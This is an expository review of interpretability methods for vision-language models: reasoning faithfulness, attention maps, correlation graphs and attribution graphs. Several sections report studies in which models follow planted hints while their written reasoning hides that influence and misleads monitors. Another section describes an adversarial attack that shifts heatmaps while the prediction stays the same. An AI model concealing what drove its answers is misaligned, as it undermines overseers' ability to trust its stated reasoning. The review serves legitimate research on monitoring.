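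A model may also settle on an answer before it writes much. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities that 18 VLMs gave to each answer after every step of their written reasoning. Models often favoured their final answer before the first step or within the first few. However, models trained to reason at length became steadily more accurate on maths diagrams as they wrote more, so their later steps were useful. Researchers could test a graph the same way by asking for an answer before the first node and after each new one. If the answer never changes, the graph is more likely to justify the answer than to have produced it, though it could still have made the model more confident.

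### Influences that written reasoning leaves out

Other experiments plant a cue in the input and check whether the model's explanation reveals its influence. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) altered the text or the image in questions about chest X-rays and examined the reasoning of six VLMs. They scored causal attribution, or whether the explanation credits what influenced the answer. Proprietary models scored 25.0% and open-source models 1.4%, though some open-source models answered just as accurately. Mentioning a cue didn't guarantee that the rest of the explanation was grounded in the evidence. Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image.

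The attribution scores agreed fairly well with the judgments of four radiologists (rank correlation 0.67). The correlation was only 0.09 for whether the explanations sounded suitably confident, so that part of the evaluation deserves little weight.

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues put entire maths problems inside images and added a misleading hint as text, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had chosen answer B. Most kinds of hint made the models more likely to give the wrong answer. Models trained to reason at length were more likely to mention the hint. But when another model that wasn't told about the hint read their reasoning, it often misclassified the hint's influence as genuine visual reasoning.

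VLMs are also poor at predicting how much they depend on an input they haven't seen. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten VLMs part of the input, such as a film's poster without its plot summary, asked whether the rest would change their answer, and then supplied it. Answers changed more often than the models predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. The median rate of change was 70.1% for film genres, while the median predicted rate was at most 9.6% on any task. The prompt had told models that repeating their answer was acceptable, which explains some of the gap. In a follow-up with two models, removing that line raised the median predicted rate for films from 10.3% to 32.0%, but in most cases the models still predicted too little change.

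All these experiments tested prose or short structured reports, not graphs. The weakness they found probably applies to graphs too, because a written graph is also text that the model generates, and the format doesn't force the model to include what influenced it. Scene graphs may be worse in one respect, because they list only what is in the picture and so can't include the professor's hint, which a paragraph could mention. A model could follow the hint and still write an accurate graph of the diagram, which would make its answer look as if it came from the image. The percentages don't apply to graphs, since they depend on the models, the cues and the scoring.

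There is also some direct evidence that answers and explanations draw on different inputs. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) used Shapley values to measure how much images and text contributed to the outputs of four VLMs. Text mattered more overall, but images contributed more to the explanations than to the answers. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently. If the pattern persists, a model could rely heavily on the image while writing its graph and then mostly on the question's wording to answer.

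Parcalabescu and Frank also argue that comparing a model's outputs before and after an edit to its input shows only whether the model is consistent with itself, not how it computes. Editing a graph the model has already written is a somewhat better test, because the model takes that graph as input when it answers. The test still can't show what the model did with the graph internally.

### Explanations that predict behaviour

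An explanation can miss some influences and still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model sees that decision and predicts what the first will say about a patient who differs in one or two respects, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is

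gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30% of the possible improvement (0.06 / 0.20). Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about its own decision rules that other models don't have.

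About 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observer models made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. It gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

These results suggest that written explanations carry information about how a model behaves. But Mayne and colleagues define faithfulness by how well an explanation predicts behaviour, and a model can state a rule accurately without having used that statement to reach its answer. Their questions were also text descriptions built from tables, not pictures. To run a similar test on scene graphs, researchers could show an observer the model's graph and answer, change the picture slightly, and ask the observer to predict the model's new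 answer. If the graph contains "jar left of pitcher", this observer should predict the answer after the jar moves better than someone who saw only the original answer.

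## Do attention maps and correlation graphs show what produced an answer?

A graph that a model writes may have played no part in its answer, whereas attention weights are part of the model's computation. Researchers draw these weights as coloured regions or as links between patches, but a highlighted patch or link did not necessarily affect the answer.

### From weights to colours and links

Each layer contains many heads, and each head computes its own set of attention weights. Within a set, each token's weights add up to 1. To colour an image, researchers typically average the weights across heads, take those of the token that produces the answer, and shade each patch by its weight.

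A graph of linked patches depends on the threshold for drawing a link. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* draws a link when the averaged weight is at least 0.1, so a patch can have at most ten incoming links. If a patch spreads its attention evenly over 196 patches, each weight is about 0.005 and the patch has no incoming links, even though it has gathered information from the whole image.

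Maps from a single layer have a further problem. By the later layers, the token for a patch of grass may contain information about the dog beside it. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

R = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

W is one layer's table of attention weights, averaged over heads. I is the identity matrix, included because each token also keeps its previous contents. Multiplying the layers' matrices together multiplies the weights along each path from the answer back to the input, then adds up the products.

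Suppose a two-layer model processes a dog patch, a grass patch and an answer token. In layer 1, the grass patch attends to the dog patch with a weight of 0.8 and to itself with a weight of 0.2, while the dog patch and answer token attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the answer token attends to the grass patch with a weight of 0.8 and to itself with a weight of 0.2.

| | Dog | Grass | Answer token |
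|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, grass patch (A₁) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Layer 2, answer token (A₂) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Rollout, answer token (R) | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

A map of layer 2 would colour only the grass. Rollout gives the dog 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is 40% of the image's total. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities, so the narrowest pipe limits each path. In this example, attention flow gives the dog and the grass 0.4 each. The colours therefore depend on both the weights and an assumption about how information combines across layers.

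Abnar and Zuidema tested these methods on a small language model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and compared the effect on the prediction with the attention scores. At the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a model that classified film reviews, though, none of the methods had a correlation above 0.14 with a different, gradient-based measure of importance. They also warned that rollout is biased towards the start of the input in models where each token can attend only to earlier ones. The language part of most current VLMs works this way.

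### What the weights leave out

An attention weight multiplies a message, which is a list of numbers computed from the attended token. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that looking only at the weights ignores the size of this message. For example, an image patch with a weight of 0.8 and a message of size 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a patch with a weight of 0.2 and a message of size 2 contributes 0.4. An attention map would colour the first patch four times as strongly, although the second contributes five times as much.

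That paper proposes measuring the length of the weighted message instead. This fixes the problem in the example, but it can't show when messages cancel out. If two patches have equal weights and send exactly opposite messages, the messages add up to zero, yet both patches appear important by either measure.

Attention maps, including those made with rollout, also leave out the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention has mixed information between tokens. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tracked the right answer's lead over its competitors inside three VLMs. At the layer where visual information had its greatest effect, feed-forward layers accounted for 48% to 82% of the growth in that lead.

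Rollout also doesn't depend on which answer the model gives. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that, for an image classifier, rollout produces the same map whichever class scores highest. If a classifier gives similar scores to "dog" and "wolf", the map can't show which patches favoured one over the other.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

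Researchers first debated this question for text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of importance. They also searched for very different weights that would leave a prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". Moving the attention to other words, notably "was", gave practically the same output, so they concluded that it was misleading to present "waste" as the reason for the prediction.

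Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention may provide one valid explanation of a model even if others exist. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each input, without showing that any trained model would produce the changed weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to produce alternative weights, the results were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. They then used the original and alternative weights to guide a simpler model that considered each word separately. The original weights worked much better than the alternatives on three of four datasets, and equally well on the fourth.

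However, they found the weak correlations convincing. On some tasks, making all the weights equal barely reduced accuracy, so the weights can't explain much there. Serrano and Smith (2019) took a middle position in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, arguing that attention predicts importance, but only noisily. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. Learned weights contain information about which words are useful, but a highlighted word didn't necessarily produce the answer. These experiments mostly used older recurrent networks with a single attention layer, while a current VLM has dozens of layers.

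### Deleting the coloured regions

*AnswerMap* (2026) tested attention maps on a current VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B. For questions the model had answered correctly, the researchers greyed out the eight highest-ranked of the image's 64 squares and asked again. The table shows how often the answer changed on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, and on GQA.

| Squares removed | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
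| Top squares from attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Top squares from the best attention layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random squares | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Top squares from AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |

AnswerMap, the paper's own method, does not use attention. Instead, it queries the model about horizontal and vertical strips of the image. Its results show that many answers did depend on a small region, which rollout usually failed to find. Rollout had ranked second in Ky and colleagues' benchmark, which scored interactions, but it did not do as well on this test.

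Attention can be a much better guide to what produced an answer. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a VLM with a component called a visual grounder. Accuracy on V* fell by 47.3 points when the regions the grounder attended to most were masked, compared with 6.1 points when random regions were masked. V* questions depend on small details, so masking the right spot can remove everything needed to answer. The result is good evidence that this component's attention shows which regions matter to the answer, but it doesn't carry over to attention averaged across all the heads in an ordinary VLM.

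Mann and colleagues found that masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered two VLMs' accuracy by 8.2 and 11.3 points. But how tightly attention was focused on one area had almost no correlation (0.001) with whether the answer was right. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) likewise found that VLMs often attend to the right evidence and still answer incorrectly. An attention map that highlights the right object is therefore a poor reason to trust an answer, even when the model relies on the highlighted patches.

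### Links to the relevant object

*Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* examined links between patches when a model was asked whether an object was in a picture. The researchers marked every patch that overlapped the object's annotated box and calculated the share of links with at least one end in a marked patch. This share averaged 13.1% across 100 right answers and 4.2% across 100 wrong ones. They interpret this as a sign that VLMs misallocate their attention.

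The difference is a correlation, and object size could produce it. If links joined patches at random, about 4% of links would touch an object covering 2% of the image, and about 13.5% would touch one covering 7%. Larger objects are also easier to recognise. The study's measure doesn't correct for size, so the same figures could arise even if the links had no effect on the answers. Comparing objects of equal size would help, but showing that the links affected the answers would require changing the attention and checking whether the answers change.

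In a different experiment, the same paper did change the attention, replacing the scores of about 30% of the heads in seven late layers of LLaVA-OneVision with random noise. Average accuracy on a broad benchmark rose slightly, from 66.8% to 67.8%. Replacing the scores of all the heads in those layers lowered accuracy to 30.1%. So the model didn't need the learned scores in some heads but depended heavily on those in others, and a map that averages the heads mixes the two kinds.

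Researchers can also test an attention link by blocking it inside the network. *From Vision to Language* (2026) explains that researchers use this method, called attention knockout, because attention patterns alone can't support causal explanations. Salazar and colleagues set the blocked link's score to minus infinity before the model computes the attention weights, so the link's weight becomes zero. They point out that any loss in performance shows how the model performs without the link, not whether it normally uses it, so they also transplanted internal states between runs.

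### Choosing which heads to read

Some researchers avoid averaging by searching for heads that attend to the relevant part of the image. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) tested twelve versions of this search on Qwen3-VL-8B. Each version ranked the heads by their attention to a known target region and selected the top 100.

Two random halves of the same data gave nearly identical selections, sharing 96 to 99 heads. But when the researchers changed only which tokens' attention they read, for example from the last token of the prompt to the words of the question, the selections typically shared just 49. A single coloured map doesn't show that an equally sensible choice of tokens might have picked out different heads.

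Kadir and Sonntag then blocked the selected heads from attending to the image. The two most important sets had been found by asking the model to locate an object and measuring attention from the words of the request. Blocking either set lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 more when the object was in the picture than when the picture was unrelated. Blocking random sets from the same layers had almost no effect, and blocking the sets selected by the last token's attention had no more effect than that. High attention to the right region can therefore help researchers find heads that the model needs, but it doesn't always.

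They also tested whether forcing the selected heads to attend to one picture in a grid of four steered the answer towards that picture. No selected set steered the model significantly better than random sets from the same layers. An answer that follows redirected attention is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found special heads, unless they compare the result with many random sets.

### Heatmaps that move while the prediction stays

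*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) showed that an attacker can change a model's heatmap without changing its prediction. The attack, X-Shift, changes an image too slightly for people to notice. In one example, CLIP still labels the picture "bench", but the heatmap moves from the bench to the background. These heatmaps show how well each patch of the image matches a piece of text, so they aren't attention maps, although they look similar.

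Across three datasets and three versions of CLIP, the average overlap between the most highlighted patches before and after the attack ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, where 1 means no change, so the effect was large in some settings and modest in others. Babadi and Karimipour also report that no probability changed by more than 0.004. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because a change of only 0.0014 accompanied a different prediction in their comparison with other attacks. In the two examples in that comparison, however, X-Shift left the predicted label unchanged.

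The attack shows that CLIP's overall prediction can stay the same while the patch-level matches change a lot, so those matches can't fully explain what determines the prediction. It doesn't show that ordinary heatmaps are wrong.

### Graphs of correlated neurons

He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, drew graphs of the network's internal activity instead of its attention. Each node is a neuron, meaning one position in the list of numbers that represents every token at a given layer. As the model processes an image and a question, each neuron has one value per token. The edge between neurons i and j is the Pearson correlation of their values:

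r = Σₜ (aᵢₜ − āᵢ)(aⱼₜ − āⱼ) / √[Σₜ (aᵢₜ − āᵢ)² × Σₜ (aⱼₜ − āⱼ)²]

where aᵢₜ is the value of neuron i for token t and āᵢ is its average over all tokens. A correlation of 1 means that the two neurons rise and fall together in exact proportion, and −1 means that one rises as the other falls. There is a separate graph for each layer, and the researchers keep only the strongest correlations, at most 20% of the possible edges.

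Every edge in the graph connects two neurons in the same layer. Suppose an earlier part of the network detects red and sends that signal to neurons X and Y. Later layers ignore Y and use X to count red objects. The graph would contain a strong edge between X and Y, although neither sends anything to the other.

He and colleagues trained probes, which are small separate networks, to predict facts about the input or the answer from these graphs. They used two kinds, a graph neural network and a simpler linear probe, and gave neither the neurons' actual values. The table shows the probes' accuracy at counting objects in artificial scenes.

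| Model | Linear probe | Graph probe |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92.0% | 96.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 60.2% | 67.9% |

The graph probe was more accurate in 15 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, but neither probe exceeded 34% accuracy on MMMU's university-level questions. The researchers also tested whether the graphs could distinguish faithful answers from hallucinated ones, which contain claims that the image doesn't support. The graph probe was right 79% to 91% of the time, while probes that used only the average meaning of the words or the length of the text never exceeded 67%.

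These results show that the correlations contain information about the scene and the answer, but the baselines are not enough to determine how much the graph adds. The text-only probes had no access to the image, and the linear probe used the same graph. A probe on the neurons' raw values would have been a more informative comparison, since the correlations are computed from those values. He and colleagues also report each probe's best test result from any point in its training, which tends to make the scores higher than they would be on new data.

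Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model used the information. In the example with X and Y, a probe could predict the number of red objects from Y just as well as from X, but the model's answer depends only on X.

### Removing hubs and changing the strongest pair

To find out which neurons affected the answers, He and colleagues added up the absolute strengths of each neuron's edges and labeled the 1% of neurons with the highest totals "hubs". They set the hubs' values to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of random neurons or of the most active neurons. Zeroing the hubs reduced accuracy the most, both on object counting and on questions about photographs.

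This is better evidence than the probes provide, because the researchers changed the model and included two controls. The hubs evidently matter to the model's performance. But the published comparison covers one layer in each of two models, layer 11 in InternVL3-1B and layer 0 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the researchers say the effect was strongest in those layers.

Some of the damage may also come from general disruption. When He and colleagues scaled one hub in InternVL3-1B and five in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, performance fell whether they increased or decreased the hubs' activity. They suggest that these neurons work within a narrow range. If so, setting them to zero may have put the network into a state it rarely enters, as can happen when image regions are deleted. Zeroing a neuron also removes everything it sends to later layers, so it tests the node but not the edges drawn from it.

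He and colleagues also tried to test an edge. In each model, they took the most strongly connected pair of neurons and replaced one neuron's values with its partner's values, the partner's values with their signs reversed, or random values. Copying the partner's values did little harm and sometimes helped slightly, random values did moderate harm, and reversed values did the most. They conclude that the graph is informative about relations between neurons as well as individual neurons.

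But the same order would appear even if neither neuron influenced the other. Suppose both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The table shows how far each replacement moves the neuron from its normal values.

| Replacement | Average squared change | At r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's values | 2(1 − r) | 0.2 |
| Random values of the same scale | 2 | 2.0 |
| Partner's values, signs reversed | 2(1 + r) | 3.8 |

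Copying the partner's values barely changes the neuron, while reversing the signs changes it most. So even if a later layer used only this neuron, not its partner, the copy would disrupt that layer least and the reversal most. A fairer test would use many pairs, including weakly correlated ones, and compare replacements that change the neuron by the same amount but either preserve or break its correlation with the partner.

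He and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are "not literal wiring diagrams". The probes show that the correlations contain information, and the hub experiments show that some of the neurons matter. Neither shows that influence travels along the edges. It can't travel between neurons in the same layer, because the network computes all of a layer's values from earlier ones. Edges that represent influence have to run from earlier parts of the network to later ones, as they do in attribution graphs.

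## How is a graph traced through a model's internal features, and what does it leave out?

An attribution graph is traced backwards from one output, such as the next word, to the features and input tokens that contributed to it. The main obstacle is the feed-forward layers, where a recognisable pattern such as "red" usually involves very many neurons. Each neuron applies its own nonlinear step, so no single connection links "red" in one layer to "red square" in a later one. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, pointed out that circuits traced through these layers can become too large to analyse. They used transcoders to avoid this problem, and *Circuit Tracing* developed the approach further.

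### Building a readable copy

A transcoder receives the same input as a feed-forward layer and learns to predict that layer's output with the formula

predicted output = Σ aᵢdᵢ

where aᵢ is the activity of feature i and dᵢ is the fixed pattern that the feature adds to the output. Training penalises both wrong predictions and having many features active at once, so most of the aᵢ are zero for any given token. Researchers hope that the few active features will each respond to something a person can name. The largest transcoder that the *Circuit Tracing* researchers trained for a small language model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token. Theirs was a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can add to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

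Researchers build the replacement model by swapping every feed-forward layer for transcoder features and keeping the original attention layers. The replacement model's predictions contain errors, so researchers adjust it for the input they want to explain. They run the original model on that input, record how far each transcoder's prediction is from the real layer's output, and add the difference back as a constant, which appears in the graph as an error node. They also record the attention weights and the normalisation factors, which rescale each token's numbers, and hold both fixed. The adjusted copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that input.

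With attention and normalisation fixed, only multiplication and addition lie between one feature and the next, so each edge has a definite value:

A = a × w

target input = sum of incoming A

Here a is the source feature's activity, and w is the strength of its connection to the target on this input, added up over every route through the attention layers and the connections that skip layers. The sum leaves out terms that don't depend on the input. In the made-up example below, the target is a "red square" feature.

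| Source | Activity (a) | Weight (w) | Contribution (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" feature | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "Square" feature | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 1.2 |

The error node, which has no name and no incoming edges, supplies a third of the total. That third can determine whether the target activates, because a feature becomes active only when its input passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1.0, "red" and "square" look like a full explanation of the target but couldn't have activated it on their own, because together they supply only 0.8.

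The remaining steps, pruning minor nodes and edges and then grouping and naming features, are choices about what to draw. In one *Circuit Tracing* example, a language model completes the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" by adding "DAG" after the N. In the finished diagram, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the word's first letter, and these feed a feature that promotes "DAG".

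### An exact match by construction

The adjusted copy's perfect match with the original is no evidence that the transcoders are good, because the error nodes make up for whatever the transcoders get wrong. If a layer outputs 10 and its transcoder predicts 3, the error node adds the missing 7. A transcoder that always predicted zero would match just as well, with an error node of 10. The mismatch appears only when something changes and the stored error no longer fits. If another input makes the layer output 6 and the transcoder predict 4, adding the stored error of 7 gives 11 instead of 6.

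Running the replacement model without corrections is a much better test. In *Circuit Tracing*, the small language model and its best replacement agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text. Errors also accumulate, because each transcoder receives inputs that earlier ones have distorted.

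In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a similar test on FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns a text prompt into an image by removing noise in four steps. They trained 32 transcoders, one for the image and one for the text in each of 16 blocks, and generated images for 512 prompts with all 32 in place. The average cosine similarity between the replacement's output and the original's was 0.78, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. The replacement's images kept the composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

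When the researchers added the corrections and froze attention and normalisation, the similarity rose to between 0.985 and 1.000, and rounding accounted for the remaining gap. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the corrected version replaced only one of the four steps at a time. The near-perfect figures come from the stored corrections, not from better transcoders. Even the lower figure doesn't cover the whole model, because 41 of FLUX's 57 blocks ran unchanged.

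In the example above, an error node supplies a third of the target's input, which is realistic. In 51 pruned graphs that explained image features in FLUX, earlier features supplied an average of 46% of the target's input, and error nodes supplied 30%. Some of these error nodes stood for features that Mazur and colleagues had found but not traced further, to save computing time. Most of the rest came directly from the model's input or was lost in pruning. Graphs of text features were much more complete, with features supplying 84% of the target's input.

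Averages can hide individual prompts on which tracing fails completely. In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

### Why the model attended there

Like attention rollout, an attribution graph takes the attention weights from the original run as given. It can therefore show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the source token.

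The graph treats attention as frozen, so it leaves out why the model attended to one word rather than another. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Language models continue with "Sally" because some of their attention heads attend to whatever followed "Aunt" before, but the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the new one. In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the right year for the end of the Second World War from three options. The graph traced its answer, "B", to the letter B beside 1945, but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Further investigation found features that seemed to mark correct answers, and interventions confirmed that they mattered. *Circuit Tracing* reports many cases in which frozen attention makes its graphs "essentially useless".

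This omission could be serious for questions about images. To name the colour of the object to the left of a circle, a model has to pick out one object among several, and it may use attention to do this. The graph could then connect a green patch to the answer "green" without showing the relation "left of", even if the model had used that relation correctly.

Freezing normalisation doesn't affect the original run, but it distorts predictions about what happens when features are changed. If a researcher greatly strengthens one feature, the real network divides all of that token's numbers by a larger amount, which weakens the token's other features. In the adjusted copy, those features keep their strength. *Circuit Tracing* suggests that this may be why the copy's predictions were often badly wrong about the size of an intervention's effects, even when they were roughly right about the direction.

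### The same answer by another route

A replacement model can reach the same answer as its original for different reasons. *Circuit Tracing* describes a possible case in which two versions of a replacement model were asked to complete an analogy by naming the country whose capital is Copenhagen. In the version with a separate transcoder for each layer, Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly strengthened each other along a long chain. The cross-layer version merged the repeated Copenhagen features into a few early ones, which removed this mutual strengthening. If the original model's features also strengthen each other this way, the simpler graph misdescribes it.

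Researchers can look for such differences by making the same change in the original and the copy. In *Circuit Tracing*, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. The researchers also removed individual features and compared the effects on other features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72 across 20 prompts.

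That is a good result, but part of it was easy to achieve because the researchers had held attention fixed in the original model too. An edge that directly joins two features is then almost certain to pass, since the intervention repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. The researchers point out that the real test is whether effects carry along a chain, so that changing A changes B, and the change in B then changes C.

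Mazur and colleagues let attention change when they removed features from the original FLUX, which made the test harder. The correlation averaged 0.68 in graphs of image features and 0.55 in those of text features. They also tested two other image generators. For each model, the table shows how well the uncorrected replacements reproduced its output and how well graphs of image features predicted the effects of removing features.

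| Image generator | Similarity of outputs | Median correlation for effects |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| SD3.5-medium | 0.92 | 0.57 |

The model whose copy matched it most closely had the least accurate graphs. This could be a coincidence, since there were only three models. The graphs for FLUX.1[schnell] also covered a different set of features, and the transcoders for SD3.5-medium had far more features active at once, which makes outputs easier to reproduce. Even so, the table is a good reason not to treat similar outputs as evidence of a similar computation.

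### Features that stayed off

A standard attribution graph includes only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature staying off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it more likely to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. *Circuit Tracing* found this by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph for the Jordan question alone would have omitted the suppressed features.

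Researchers can trace the inputs of an inactive feature if they already suspect that it matters. In the graph of a cat feature in FLUX, Mazur and colleagues found a feature that responded to the word "dog" and had negative edges, which suggested that it kept cats out of pictures of dogs. They tested this on 36 images whose prompts asked for a dog. Reversing the suppressing feature alone never produced a cat, and removing the dog features alone produced one cat. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 13 images. The combined test used different intervention strengths from the separate tests, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the result supports the existence of an edge that most diagrams would have left out.

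### Choosing how much to draw

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, researchers ignore the edges' signs and scale each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. To find a node's total influence on the output, they multiply the edge values along each path from the node to the output, then add up the results. By default, *Circuit Tracing* keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of this influence, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph.

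Two scores measure how much of the computation in the copy a graph covers. Completeness is the share of the nodes' incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. Pruned nodes count as errors in both scores.

Suppose the output depends only on the "red square" feature from the earlier example, and "red" and "square" get all their input from the tokens. A third of the influence on the output comes from the error node, so the replacement score is 0.67. The completeness score is 0.88 because the output, "red" and "square" get no input from error nodes, which raises the average.

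The gap between the scores widens as paths get longer. If 80% of every node's input comes from sources other than error nodes, 64% is traceable after two steps and only 41% after four. In one *Circuit Tracing* example, switching from a separate transcoder for each layer to a cross-layer transcoder raised completeness from 0.78 to 0.80 and replacement from 0.37 to 0.61. Cross-layer transcoders score higher partly because they shorten paths, but this shortening also made the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark disappear. A higher replacement score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful graph. Neither score measures how well the copy matches the original model.

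The next table shows how the choice of threshold changed the graph of another acronym.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams that readers see are usually smaller still. *Circuit Tracing* deliberately doesn't measure whether its simplified diagrams are sufficient to explain the output, because they leave out necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. These omissions make the diagrams easier to read, but readers can't tell how much of the computation is missing.

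The same feature can be active on hundreds of patches of an image, so Mazur and colleagues simplify the graph further by adding up the feature's contributions across all of them. If a feature raises the target's input by 5 in one part of the image and lowers it by 5 in another, its combined edge is zero. They keep a separate map of where each feature was active, but the map doesn't show where its effect was positive or negative.

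### Grouping and naming the features

Transcoder features are often narrower than the concepts people want to show in a diagram. In *Circuit Tracing*, researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A diagram box labelled "say 'during'" would therefore have to combine several features that seem to have the same function. The researchers grouped such features by hand, choosing the similarities that mattered for the mechanism they wanted to describe.

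The names researchers give to features can also be wrong. While studying addition, the researchers thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the mistake by checking the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can run a similar check for a concept like "harmful request".

A convincing name for a feature isn't evidence that the network uses it either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders but reconstruct a network's activity instead of predicting a layer's output. Some sparse autoencoders whose features barely changed from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

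*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) replaced manual grouping with fixed rules. A language model writes a few variations on the original prompt, and the rules classify each feature by the words on which it is most active. One feature that seemed to respond to the word "is" was active across the variations on "is", "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so the rules named it "Say (capital)".

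For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the rules sorted 458 features into eight groups. The resulting graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. People made a diagram with 21 features in five groups, which scored 0.70 and 0.30. The automated graph scored higher on both measures, but it has more than twenty times as many features, and adding features tends to raise both scores.

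Birardi and Paulo therefore tested the groups on the model, Gemma-2-2B. They weakened the features for a city in one state, the state's name and its capital, strengthened those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and checked whether the model now named Austin. It did so for 40 of 49 states with the automated groups and for 38 with the human-made Dallas groups. Changing random features never produced Austin, and changing the most influential features, chosen without regard to their names, produced it for at most six states.

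The rules worked less well elsewhere. They redirected the answer for 73% of all pairs of states but only 19% of pairs of paintings, where the task was to give the painter's first name. A pair counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked, after a search for an effective strength. Random features tested with the same search never exceeded 8% in any subject, so the names evidently correspond to something the model uses. But the swaps tested groups of features, not the edges between them.

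### Graphs as hypotheses

Defenders of attribution graphs would accept much of this criticism. *Circuit Tracing* presents its graphs as a source of hypotheses that need testing in the original model. In an article on Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore such graphs, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology, since both deal with complex mechanisms that nobody deliberately programmed. On this view, an incomplete graph is still useful if it suggests good experiments.

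Some experiments have been impressive. For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the paths for the size stayed mostly intact, but the answer changed from 95 to 98. The 8 is the last digit the model would get by adding 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have changed the answer to 92, but the model answered 91.

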